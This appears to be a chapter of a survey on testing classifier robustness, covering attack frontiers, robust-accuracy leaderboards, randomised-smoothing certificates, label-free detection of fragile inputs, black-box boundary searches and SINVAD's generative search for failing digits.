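### Adversarial Frontiers: how good is the attack?

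In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed a way to measure how close an attack comes to the best available one. They ran a pool of seven minimum-norm solvers, with extra runs starting from random points and targeting particular wrong classes. For each input, they kept the smallest distance any run found. The curve from these distances is the **attack frontier**. It is only an upper bound, but the tightest one the pool can give.

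They then score an attack by the area between its curve and the frontier. The attack optimality index is

(ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the frontier),

where ε_min is the size at which the frontier reaches zero. Take the five distances above as the frontier. The denominator is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.6. An attack that found 0.5 instead of 0.4 for the third input, and matched the frontier elsewhere, would have an area of 0.62 and an index of 0.58/0.6, or about 97%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best distance for every input.

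Running the whole pool on every model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues chose a smaller set with a greedy procedure. It starts with no queries assigned to any attack. Each round, it considers every way of raising one attack's allowance, in steps of 100 queries up to 1,000 per run, and applies the increase that improves the index most per extra query. It repeats this until it has used up the query budget or no increase helps. The procedure may not find the best combination, but because allowances only grow, a tester can stop at 4,000 queries per image and later extend the same run to 8,000 or 12,000.

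The resulting mixtures differ greatly by norm. Under l0, which counts how many values changed, 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries went to one solver designed for that norm. Under l-infinity, 2,400 went to a minimum-norm version of APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio.

Scionis and colleagues built the mixtures on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. On average, the index on the 13 held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of the index on the 17, so the mixtures didn't overfit to the models they were built on. The table shows the number of held-out models on which the new mixture did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the benchmark's usual perturbation size.

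| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Single size: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Average advantage at the single size, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 / 12 / 13 of 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| l2 | 12 / 12 / 12 of 13 | 13 / 13 / 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 9 / 10 / 10 of 13 | 4 / 5 / 5 of 13 | −0.2 points (AutoAttack ahead) |

The advantage is clearest under l2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the 12,000-query mixture left 15.5%. Of the 1,000 images tested, at least 48 that AutoAttack had passed as robust therefore had a change within the limit that flipped the answer. Under l-infinity, the most studied norm, the new mixtures gave little improvement.

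The comparison's design partly favours the new method. The frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the mixtures, so an attack from outside the pool gets no credit for finding a smaller change. AutoAttack targets one fixed size, and its curve here connects at most ten points. It also stops early on weak models. Under l1 it never used more than 3,682 queries per image on the held-out models, so the mixture that matched or beat it on all 13 used more than three times as many. The pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unreliable against defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack's fourth attack is an advantage against those defences.

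Rankings of classifiers also depend on the perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten sizes. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved five or more places, and under l-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of this probably reflects near-ties, since every model's accuracy falls towards zero as the perturbation grows, and small differences can reorder them there. But some accuracy curves cross beyond the usual size, and in those cases the model that ranks higher on the leaderboard is weaker against larger changes.

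One way to rank models without choosing a size of change is to compare each model's area with that of a "defence frontier", which uses the largest distance that any model in the set achieved for each image. The ranking still depends heavily on the norm used to measure the change. One CIFAR-10 model, trained on l-infinity changes, came first of 20 under l-infinity, 13th under l0, 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. A tester who expects an attacker to alter a few pixels drastically would want a different model.

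The curves also make it possible to reject a new model early. If its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an old model's curve after 12,000, further queries can only lower the new curve. Scionis and colleagues treat the comparison as settled at that point, but it is settled only for this set of attacks, because the old model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it.

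### The best robust accuracies on record

The most robust classifiers on the leaderboards are still far from ordinary accuracy. The first two rows below come from RobustBench in early April 2026. The other two use AutoAttack alone and come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of 186 models on the leaderboard.

| Test images | Largest allowed change | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images |
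|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The last two figures are probably somewhat high. Both are for MeanSparse models, and stronger attacks cut the scores of three other MeanSparse models, including one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, by 2.2 to 3.1 points. The leaderboard may also omit better models. Bunzel notes that its newest entry dates from 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claimed an l-infinity result on ImageNet 11.4 points above the previous record.

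Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture, and the average gap was 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. The lower accuracy may be why an organisation would deploy a classifier that any serious attack can fool on every image.

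### A lower bound from adding noise

An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips an answer, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size flips it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a widely used certification method, randomised smoothing, in 2019. The tester makes many copies of an input, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The class that comes up most often is the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier.

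If the most common class comes up with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an l2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

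The linear classifier shows where the formula comes from. Only noise at right angles to the boundary can change the classifier's answer. The point (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary, which is 1.6 standard deviations when σ = 0.25, so about 94.5% of noisy copies get the answer A. Putting 0.945 into the formula gives 0.4, the exact distance. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case. For a given p, no classifier has a smoothed boundary closer to the point than R, so the tester doesn't need to know the network's internals.

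In practice p is unknown, so the tester estimates a lower limit for it from a finite number of copies. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993 and R is about 0.95. No input can get a larger radius at that noise level without more copies. More noise raises the maximum radius but makes the images harder to classify.

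The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so an organisation that deploys the original network gets no guarantee. It also covers only small l-infinity changes. In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of ε to every value has an l2 size of about 55ε, so an l2 radius of 0.32 only covers l-infinity changes up to about 1.5/255, far below the benchmark's 8/255.

When a classifier has been both attacked and certified, its true robust accuracy lies between the two results. One small network on RobustBench, certified by a different method, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the most accurate robust models on RobustBench have no such proof.

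### When the altered image really has changed class

Every search described so far counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label, which is valid only if the change preserves the true class. Tramèr and colleagues showed that large l-infinity changes to handwritten digits could make people read a different digit. The benchmark limit for photographs is much smaller, and many researchers assumed that changes within it would not affect people's answers.

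Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10. They trained the network that now tops the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, using 300 million synthetic images, and ran a small study in which people classified images that AutoAttack had altered to fool it. They estimate that people classify about 90% of attacked images correctly, and attribute the other 10% to images that no longer fit their original label, such as a horse that people no longer called a horse. Their projections of how robustness grows with computing power also level off near 90%, which they take as support for the human figure. The agreement is only suggestive, because the study was small and the projections extrapolate a long way.

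The top network on the leaderboard scores 73.71%, so it fails on about 26% of attacked images. If the estimate is about right, perhaps 10 of those 26 points are images whose old label is no longer correct, and the network's new answer may be defensible. A perfect classifier would then score about 90% on this benchmark, which puts the top network about 16 points below the achievable limit rather than 26.

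An ordinary network's answer usually flips under changes too small to alter what anyone sees. Flipping a robust network's answer takes a larger change, which tends to look like the other class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that altered images trick people more easily when the attacked network was robustly trained. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions only that people seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have limited time, but in both the Gaziv and Bartoldson work, some people chose the wrong category even with time to look. Anyone who uses adversarial search to list a robust classifier's failures should therefore have people relabel the altered images before counting them as errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also argue that attacks should produce only images that still fit their label.

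Limiting the size of a change is a stand-in for requiring that people would still give the same answer. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resisting such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They argue that the problem of small changes to images was unusually easy to study, because the goal was plain, success was easy to count, and automated attacks found worse cases than people could. Even so, they regard it as largely unsolved after a decade, and say many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

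The paper mainly argues that evaluation is getting harder as the field turns to language models. Text is made of separate symbols, so gradients help less, and the best attacks still often come from people working by hand. It is also harder to judge whether an attack has succeeded, and companies update their models without announcing it, so others cannot repeat a test. The paper supports this argument with case studies and does not measure how much harder evaluation has become. Much of it doesn't apply to a spam filter, which has two possible answers and a known correct one. But a tester who rewords an email to get it past the filter has no numerical limit like the 8/255 used for images, and must decide case by case whether the reworded message is still the same spam.

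## Can fragile inputs be found without labels or access to the model's internals?

An organisation that buys a classifier can usually submit inputs and see the outputs, but it has few labels and no access to gradients. Its options for finding fragile inputs depend partly on whether the same inputs are fragile for every network. If they are, a tester can find them using their own networks, without querying the deployed one.

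### Are the same images fragile for every network?

Raina and Gales tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the strict threshold described earlier to decide which images were attackable for one network and which universally, for all of them. They gave themselves full access to three "seen" networks of different designs (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet) and kept a fourth, a Wide ResNet, as the unseen target. They then built a detector:

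1. For each of 10,000 images held back from training, they used the fast gradient sign method to find the smallest change that flipped each seen network's answer.
2. For each seen network, they trained a small classifier to predict from the network's internal representation of an image whether the image is attackable.
3. For a new image, they averaged the three predictions and raised the average to a power, because an image is less likely to be attackable for four networks than for one.

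At step 3 the detector needs no label or access to the target. Raina and Gales compared it with two simpler methods that flag the images with the lowest confidence. One uses the target's confidence, and the other averages the confidence of the three seen networks. The table gives the F1 scores on the 10,000 test images of each dataset.

| Images to find | Dataset | Target's own confidence | Seen networks' confidence | Trained detector |
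|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable for the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable for all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Attackable for the target, but not for all three others | CIFAR-10 | 0.239 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.271 |
| Attackable for the target alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
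| | CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Robust for all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

F1 depends on how common the fragile images are as well as on how well a detector finds them, so the scores near zero for images that are fragile for the target alone don't by themselves show that the detectors failed completely. If a share p of the images is attackable, a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Raina and Gales report each method's F1 at its best cut-off, which can't be worse than flagging everything, so a low score means p must be small. A score of 0.006 means that at most about 30 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were attackable for the Wide ResNet alone. For CIFAR-100, a score of 0.018 means at most about 90 were.

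With so few images to find, even a good detector would score low. One that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged 300 others would have an F1 of only 0.17. That is still far above 0.006, and all three methods have the same score on CIFAR-100, as one would expect if the best any of them could do was to flag everything. So none of the methods can find these images.

This is fairly good evidence that fragility belongs mostly to the image, at least among these four networks. If each network had been fragile on its own random half of the images, one image in sixteen would have been fragile for the last network alone, but fewer than one in a hundred were. The comparison is rough because the fragile share differs from network to network. Some fragility depends on the network. By the same reasoning, up to about 11% of CIFAR-10 images could be attackable for the target but not for all three of the others.

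### How good a guide is confidence?

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. The table only weakly supports this for fragile images. On CIFAR-10, the target's own confidence beat the detector in three of the four comparisons, and on CIFAR-100 the detector's lead was at most 0.04.

The detector did better when Raina and Gales measured fragility with PGD, a stronger attack than the one it had learned from. For images attackable on all four networks, with the threshold lowered to 0.03, its F1 on CIFAR-10 was 0.777, compared with 0.636 for the target's own confidence and 0.754 for the average confidence of the three seen networks. A tester with a few networks of their own could therefore get most of the benefit by averaging those networks' confidence, without training a detector.

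The detector's main advantage was in finding robust images. At most 1.3% of the CIFAR-100 images were robust for all four networks, so flagging every image would have scored no more than 0.026, while the detector scored 0.565. Some of those images may only have looked robust, because the distances came from a one-step attack. With PGD and a lower threshold for robustness, the detector's score fell to 0.233, still well above 0.006, the best score from either confidence method.

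The choice of attack had little effect on which images ranked as most fragile. Raina and Gales ranked the images by the size of the change that the fast gradient sign method needed, then again with each of five other attacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.82 and 0.95 for every network and dataset. A tester who only wants to know which images are most fragile can therefore use an attack that takes little compute, even though it overstates the distances.

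They also tried using the detector to save computation in adversarial training, where most of the extra work is attacking each training image. They attacked only some of the CIFAR-10 images, chosen by the detector's ranking, by the target's uncertainty, or at random, and further trained the Wide ResNet on the attacked images. The detector's ranking gave the most robust network at every fraction they tried, and attacking 40% of the images was enough for competitive robustness. They tested only one network on one dataset. They also measured robustness with PGD alone, so a stronger set of attacks might narrow the differences.

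### In text, fragility depends on the attack

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so an attack rewords a sentence and needs a measure of how much the meaning has changed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) uses the distance between the embeddings of the original and reworded texts, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning. It defines a text as attackable if a rewording that moves it less than 0.15 flips the classifier's answer.

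The text experiment had the same design as the one on images. The language models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were the seen models, and Electra was the target. All four classified film reviews as positive or negative and tweets by emotion. The attack was TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. Confidence was a much poorer guide than it had been for images. For finding film reviews on which Electra could be attacked, the detector had an F1 of 0.461, compared with 0.244 for Electra's own confidence. For tweets, the scores were 0.516 and 0.457.

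The detector lost its advantage under BAE, another attack, which replaces words with ones that a language model suggests. On film reviews, the detector and both confidence methods all scored 0.555 at finding the texts that were universally attackable by BAE. By the formula above, flagging every review would give the same score if about 38% of them were attackable. The rank correlation between the two attacks' distances was between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model and dataset, so a text's fragility under TextFooler was almost no help in predicting its fragility under BAE.

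Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' rules. Each attack permits different rewordings, so the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer can be small under one attack's rules and large under another's. They ran four attacks on the film reviews at their default settings. Each attack alone flipped 61% to 85% of the correctly classified reviews, depending on the model, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98% of them. A tester therefore has to decide which rewordings count before listing fragile texts, and a list made with a single attack will leave out many texts that a different attacker could exploit.

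### What share of a population can an attacker flip?

A tester may care more about how many texts are fragile than about which ones are. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) defines *population attackability* as the share of inputs for which an attacker could flip the classifier's answer without changing the meaning by more than a budget η. A second model, the proxy, measures the change in meaning.

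Their theory treats small rewordings as continuous movements, u, away from the original text. A movement costs √(uᵀBu) of the budget, where the matrix B records how strongly the proxy's embedding responds to each direction of rewording. It changes the classifier's score by wᵀJu, where J records how the classifier's internal representation responds and w is the direction at right angles to the boundary. The largest change in score that an attacker can buy with a budget of η is then η√Σ, with

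Σ(x) = wᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ w.

The attack succeeds if this is larger than the margin γ(x), so the smallest budget that flips the answer is

Z(x) = γ(x) / √Σ(x).

This has the same form as the earlier distance estimate, the margin divided by the length of the gradient. If the margin is 2 and each unit of change in meaning shifts the score by up to 5, Z is 0.4. An attacker looks for rewordings that barely affect the proxy but strongly affect the classifier's score. These rewordings make Σ large and Z small.

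Population attackability at η is the probability that a randomly drawn input has Z below η. Computing it requires no labels, as with any search for unstable answers. A drawback is that it also counts an input as fragile when the classifier is wrong and a rewording would correct it. For a fixed classifier and n randomly drawn inputs, the estimated curve is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true curve at every η, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 190 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way.

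Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They drew 200 sentences and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly (so this test used labels). Of these, 185 had usable paraphrases, usually about 35 each. A low Z was a good sign that a paraphrase within a typical budget would flip the answer. Given one sentence with such a paraphrase and one without, Z ranked the first as more fragile 91% of the time. The correlation between Z and the size of the smallest change that actually flipped the answer was more modest, at 0.58.

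Z was much less accurate as a distance. It was smaller than the actual flip distance for every sentence plotted, because the straight-line approximation overstates how far a rewording moves the score. At the largest budgets, the theory estimated that about 97% of sentences could be attacked, while a search through all the generated paraphrases found flips within the budget for about 39%. The theory overestimates the true share, and the search underestimates it because it can only find flips among the generated paraphrases. The search found flips for 11% of sentences with four paraphrases each and 31% with 25, so a longer list would probably have found more.

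If a search flips none of 300 randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence it could flip less than 1% of the population. A different search might flip many more.

The theory removes the need for labels, but computing Z still requires derivatives of the classifier's internal representation, which a customer with black-box access does not have.

### Measuring distance from answers alone

A tester who sees only the classifier's answers can still find a point on its decision boundary, given two inputs that it puts in different classes. The answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. To find where, the tester uses bisection, which means submitting the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends get different answers, and repeating.

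Suppose the tester doesn't know that the earlier linear classifier's boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The classifier outputs A at (1, 1) and B at (−1, 1), which is 2 units away.

| Query | Point submitted | Answer | Boundary now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | B | x₁ = 0 and 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | A | x₁ = 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1) | B | x₁ = 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.375, 1) | A | x₁ = 0.25 and 0.375 |

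Each bisection query halves the interval that contains the crossing point. After ten queries the tester knows it to within 0.002, and it lies at about (0.333, 1), a distance of 0.667 from the start. But the nearest point on the boundary is only 0.4 away, in a direction the tester didn't try. Bisection locates the boundary precisely along one line but gives only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation.

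To do better, the tester has to find the boundary's orientation. A second bisection, from (1, 1) towards (1, −1), finds a crossing at (1, 0.5). Two points determine a straight line in two dimensions, so the tester can compute the exact distance of 0.4 after about 20 queries.

This method doesn't scale well. For an image with 3,072 numbers, locating a flat boundary this way takes 3,072 crossing points. At ten queries each, that is about 31,000 queries for one image, compared with the 4,000 to 12,000 per image that Scionis and colleagues allowed their gradient attacks. A network's boundary also curves, so the tester would have to repeat the estimate closer to the original image. Testing 2,000 images would take over 60 million queries, which is a serious obstacle if the provider charges per query or limits the query rate.

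Practical methods use fewer queries by accepting a rougher direction. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts from a version of the image that the classifier already labels differently, for instance because of heavy random noise. It takes a random step along the boundary, then a small step towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the label is still different. Over many steps the altered image gets closer to the original. The attack needs no gradients or confidence scores. Like bisection, it gives an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label, and stopping early makes the bound looser.

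### Using distance to decide what to label

A classifier may well be right about a fragile input, but an organisation often wants to find its mistakes, particularly the confident ones. Labelling the predictions with the lowest confidence finds many mistakes but no confident ones. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, proposed a search for confident predictions whose inputs are surprisingly close to the decision boundary. They hypothesise that such a prediction relies on a brittle feature of the image, such as the background colour, and deserves less confidence than the classifier reports.

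The search has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on a set of unlabelled images and record each answer and its confidence.
2. Use the Boundary Attack to make an altered version of each image that gets a different answer, and measure the average change per pixel.
3. Plot the size of the change against confidence and fit a smooth curve through the points. The curve gives the change one would expect to need at each level of confidence.
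4. Subtract the expected change from the actual one. The result is the image's *adversarial distance*, which is negative when the image was easier to flip than others of similar confidence.
5. Send the images with the lowest adversarial distances to a person for labelling.

Suppose images with 95% confidence typically need an average change of 0.020 per pixel to flip, and images with 70% confidence need 0.009. If an image with 70% confidence flips at 0.008, its adversarial distance is −0.001, which is unremarkable. If an image with 95% confidence flips at 0.008, its distance is −0.012, which puts it near the front of the queue.

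Bennette and colleagues judge a search by comparing the mistakes it finds with the number that the classifier's confidence predicts. If the classifier is 90% confident in each of 50 answers, about five should be wrong. They call the ratio the standardised discovery ratio:

SDR = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the labelled images.

Finding ten mistakes among those 50 answers gives an SDR of 2. Before the test, they rescaled each classifier's scores so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy on validation images. An ordinary network tends to be overconfident in general, so without this step any search would score above 1. The rescaling doesn't affect the distances.

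The search was tested on three two-class classifiers, each with a deliberately planted flaw. The first told cats from dogs and was trained without any black cats. The second told men's faces from women's and was trained on colour photographs but tested on greyscale ones. The third classified footwear and was trained for too long. Each search was repeated 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 images, with 50 labels per run, and considered only answers with more than 65% confidence.

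On cats and dogs, random sampling had an SDR close to 1, while the adversarial distance search had an SDR of 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50. The classifier was about as confident on the images the search chose as on the random ones, so the extra mistakes did not come from picking doubtful cases. The search's first finds were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds that the classifier took for cats, as one would expect after training without black cats. On greyscale faces, even random sampling found nearly twice as many mistakes as confidence predicted, and the search still did better. The search had the highest average SDR on all three problems.

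Labelling the least confident answers found more mistakes in total than the adversarial distance search did, although it found only about as many as confidence predicted on cats and dogs and on footwear, and nearly twice as many on greyscale faces. It is the better choice for an organisation that wants to correct as many errors as possible with 50 labels. The adversarial distance search is better for finding mistakes that the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal. Its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, since the most suspicious images come first. The flaws were planted and fairly large, so the experiments don't show how well the search finds the scattered, unplanned mistakes of a carefully trained classifier.

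### The same search for data that are not images

The Boundary Attack that Bennette and colleagues used was designed for images. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, replaced it with an attack for any data made of numbers, such as bank records. It needs the classifier's confidence as well as its answer, and it works through a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the classifier:

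1. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs, spread evenly over the range of each feature, and submit them to the classifier.
2. Train the surrogate to predict the confidence that the classifier reports for the class of interest.
3. For each real input, step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method, until the real classifier's answer changes.

The surrogate supplies only the direction, and the search stops when the real classifier's label changes. A poor surrogate can therefore lengthen the path to the boundary but cannot produce a false label change. Apart from the queries in step 3, the method uses a fixed 50,000 queries, however many inputs the tester checks.

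They tested it on support vector machines trained on deliberately skewed data for three tasks: telling objective sentences from subjective ones, nasal speech sounds from oral ones, and one group of yeast proteins from another. They ran each search 100 times on sets of 250 inputs, with 50 labels per run.

| Task | Features per input | SDR of the adversarial distance search | Other searches |
|---|---|---|---|
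| Sentences | 10 | about 1 | below 1 |
| Speech sounds | 6 | about 2, from early on | mostly about 1 |
| Yeast | 2 | well above 1, falling with more labels | above 1, but lower |

The score of about 1 for sentences is reasonable, because that classifier was hardly overconfident about the class in question, which left little for the search to find. On speech sounds, a rival method that uses the labels to learn which kinds of prediction tend to be wrong also reached 2, but only after using a good part of its budget before finding its first mistakes. Bennette and colleagues suggest starting with adversarial distance and then giving the mistakes it finds to such a method. As with images, their search did not always find the most errors.

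All three tasks had at most ten features. Evenly spread artificial inputs cover a space of two or ten dimensions tolerably well, but in a space of 3,072 dimensions nearly all of them would look like static, and a surrogate trained on static could be of little use for photographs. Bennette and colleagues expect the method to work less well as the number of features grows, and suggest training the surrogate on real unlabelled data instead. They did not test classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose decision boundaries lie further from the inputs.

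### Letting classifiers disagree

If two classifiers give different answers to the same image, and the image has one correct class, at least one of them is wrong. Detecting this requires no attack or label, though identifying which one is wrong does require a label.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a contest on this fact in *I Am Going MAD*, which introduced the Maximum Discrepancy competition. They entered eleven classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes run from dog breeds to kitchen utensils, and collected a large pool of unlabelled images. For each pair of classifiers, the procedure is as follows:

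1. Both classifiers label every image in the pool.
2. For each image, a program measures how far apart the two answers are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Two breeds of terrier sit close together, while a terrier and a teapot are far apart.
3. The program picks the few images with the largest distance between the answers.
4. People label those images, which shows which classifier was right, or that both were wrong.

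Combining the results from all the pairs gives a ranking of the classifiers. The number of labels depends on the number of pairs, not the size of the pool, so the organisers can use as large a pool as they can run the classifiers on. Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs, so at 30 images per pair, for example, people would label at most 1,650 images. Adding a twelfth classifier would create only 11 new pairs.

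An organisation with a single deployed classifier can use the same procedure to compare it with any other model for the task, including a rival vendor's, because the procedure needs only the models' answers. Choosing by WordNet distance favours glaring mistakes over common ones. A classifier that constantly confuses two breeds of terrier might do well in the contest, since those disagreements rank low. With a spam filter, which has only two possible answers, every disagreement is equally large, so the tester would need another rule for choosing among them, such as the two models' confidence.

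Disagreement between two classifiers cannot reveal a mistake that both make in the same way. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of images, and they give the same wrong answer on 12% of all images. Disagreement can then reveal the deployed classifier's errors on only the other 8%, so three-fifths of its errors go undetected however large the pool is. Adding classifiers helps only if at least one of them avoids the shared mistake.

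Such overlap is likely between networks trained on the same images. In the CIFAR experiments, hardly any images were fragile for the Wide ResNet alone, although the four networks had different designs. Those experiments measured fragility, not error, but networks that are fragile on the same images may well misclassify the same ones too. A comparison model trained on different data would probably expose more errors than another network trained on ImageNet.

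## How are new failing inputs generated and grouped into kinds?

Ranking labelled data and comparing classifiers both need inputs that somebody has already collected, and adversarial search stays close to one such input. Testers can also make new inputs with a generative model, a network that learns from a dataset to produce similar images. This can find failures that no test set contains, but nobody knows in advance which class a generated image belongs to. A productive search also finds more failures than anyone can review, so testers need a way to sort them into kinds.

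### Why searching the pixels gives static

A handwritten digit from MNIST is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. An algorithm that can set all 784 pixels freely will almost never produce a digit, because nearly every combination of pixel values looks like television static. Most adversarial attacks avoid this by starting from a real image and limiting how much they change it.

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compared a search over pixels with a search over the internal numbers of a generative model. Both searches started from random values and aimed for a set level of "surprise", a measure of how much a network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training images. They did about equally well by that measure, but the pixel search produced an image with no overall structure, while the other produced something like a digit. Kang and colleagues argue that unrealistic failures are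 of little use because they are unlikely to occur in practice and don't tell a developer what to fix.

### How SINVAD searches

SINVAD uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. The encoder E turns an image into a latent vector, which is a list of numbers (400 in the MNIST experiments), and the decoder D turns a latent vector back into an image. Training pushes the decoded image to resemble the original and the latent vectors to follow a bell curve. As a result, a small change to a latent vector usually changes the shape of a digit and seldom adds noise.

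The search looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, as a minimum-norm attack does, but measures the change between latent vectors. It gives each candidate image i a fitness, where lower is better:

- infinity, if the classifier gives i the same class as the starting image i₀;
- ‖E(i) − E(i₀)‖, the distance between the two latent vectors, otherwise.

Suppose the latent vectors had only two numbers and the starting image, a 4, were at (0, 0). A candidate at (1, 1) that the classifier still reads as 4 has infinite fitness. If the classifier reads candidates at (2, 0) and (1, 0.5) as 9, their fitnesses are 2 and about 1.12, so the one at (1, 0.5) is the better candidate.

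A genetic algorithm does the searching:

1. Encode a test image, then make a population of variants by adding random noise to its latent vector.
2. Decode every variant, submit the images to the classifier and compute their fitness.
3. Keep the ten best. Make each new variant by cutting two of their vectors at the same random point and joining the first part of one to the second part of the other.
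4. Add noise to the new variants, and reset some of their numbers to the starting image's values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds and return the best image.

SINVAD's fitness function uses only the classifier's answers, so the method also works with black-box access if the tester has enough similar images to train a VAE. With a different fitness function, it can generate images on which two classifiers disagree, whereas the Maximum Discrepancy competition searches for such images in a pool of photographs.

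SINVAD's search reaches the decision boundary. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), the fuller account of the method, reports that the classifier's confidence in its top two classes differed by 0.064 on average for SINVAD's MNIST images, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images.

### Does the generated image still show a 4?

An image near the classifier's boundary may also be ambiguous to people. Kang and colleagues took 100 images each from MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters) and altered every one with SINVAD, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini and Wagner attack. About 300 people per dataset rated, from 1 to 5, how much an image resembled each of the two classes that the classifier had trouble choosing between. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. For example, if a person rates an image's resemblance to a 7 as 5 and to a 9 as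 1, the confusion score is 1. If both ratings are 3, the score is 5.

SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four versions, including the original, in 55% of the MNIST cases and 58% of the EMNIST cases. Static would be equally unlike both digits, so the researchers also checked the sum of the two ratings. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 6.24 for real digits, whereas an image that resembles neither class would get about 2.

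This is good evidence that SINVAD produces digit-like images, but the raters did not say whether an image still belonged to its original class. If they saw a 7 and a 9 equally in an image, it has no single correct label for the classifier to get wrong. Such an image shows where the classifier's boundary lies and that people are also unsure there.

### The class escape rate

SINVAD can also measure how easily images of one class turn into another. The tester picks a target class and makes the fitness infinite unless the classifier outputs that class. Many of these searches fail to reach the target. The **class escape rate** from class A to class B is the share of searches starting from an image of class A that end with an image the classifier labels as B.

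Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 searches for every ordered pair of digits and compared the results with the errors the same classifier made on the MNIST test set.

| Confusion | Errors on the test set | Successful searches out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 read as 3 | 3 of 974 | 987 |
| 4 read as 9 | 7 of 982 | 940 |
| 4 read as 7 | 0 of 982 | 921 |
| 1 read as 0 | 0 of 1,135 | 172 |
| 7 read as 6 | 0 of 1,028 | 166 |

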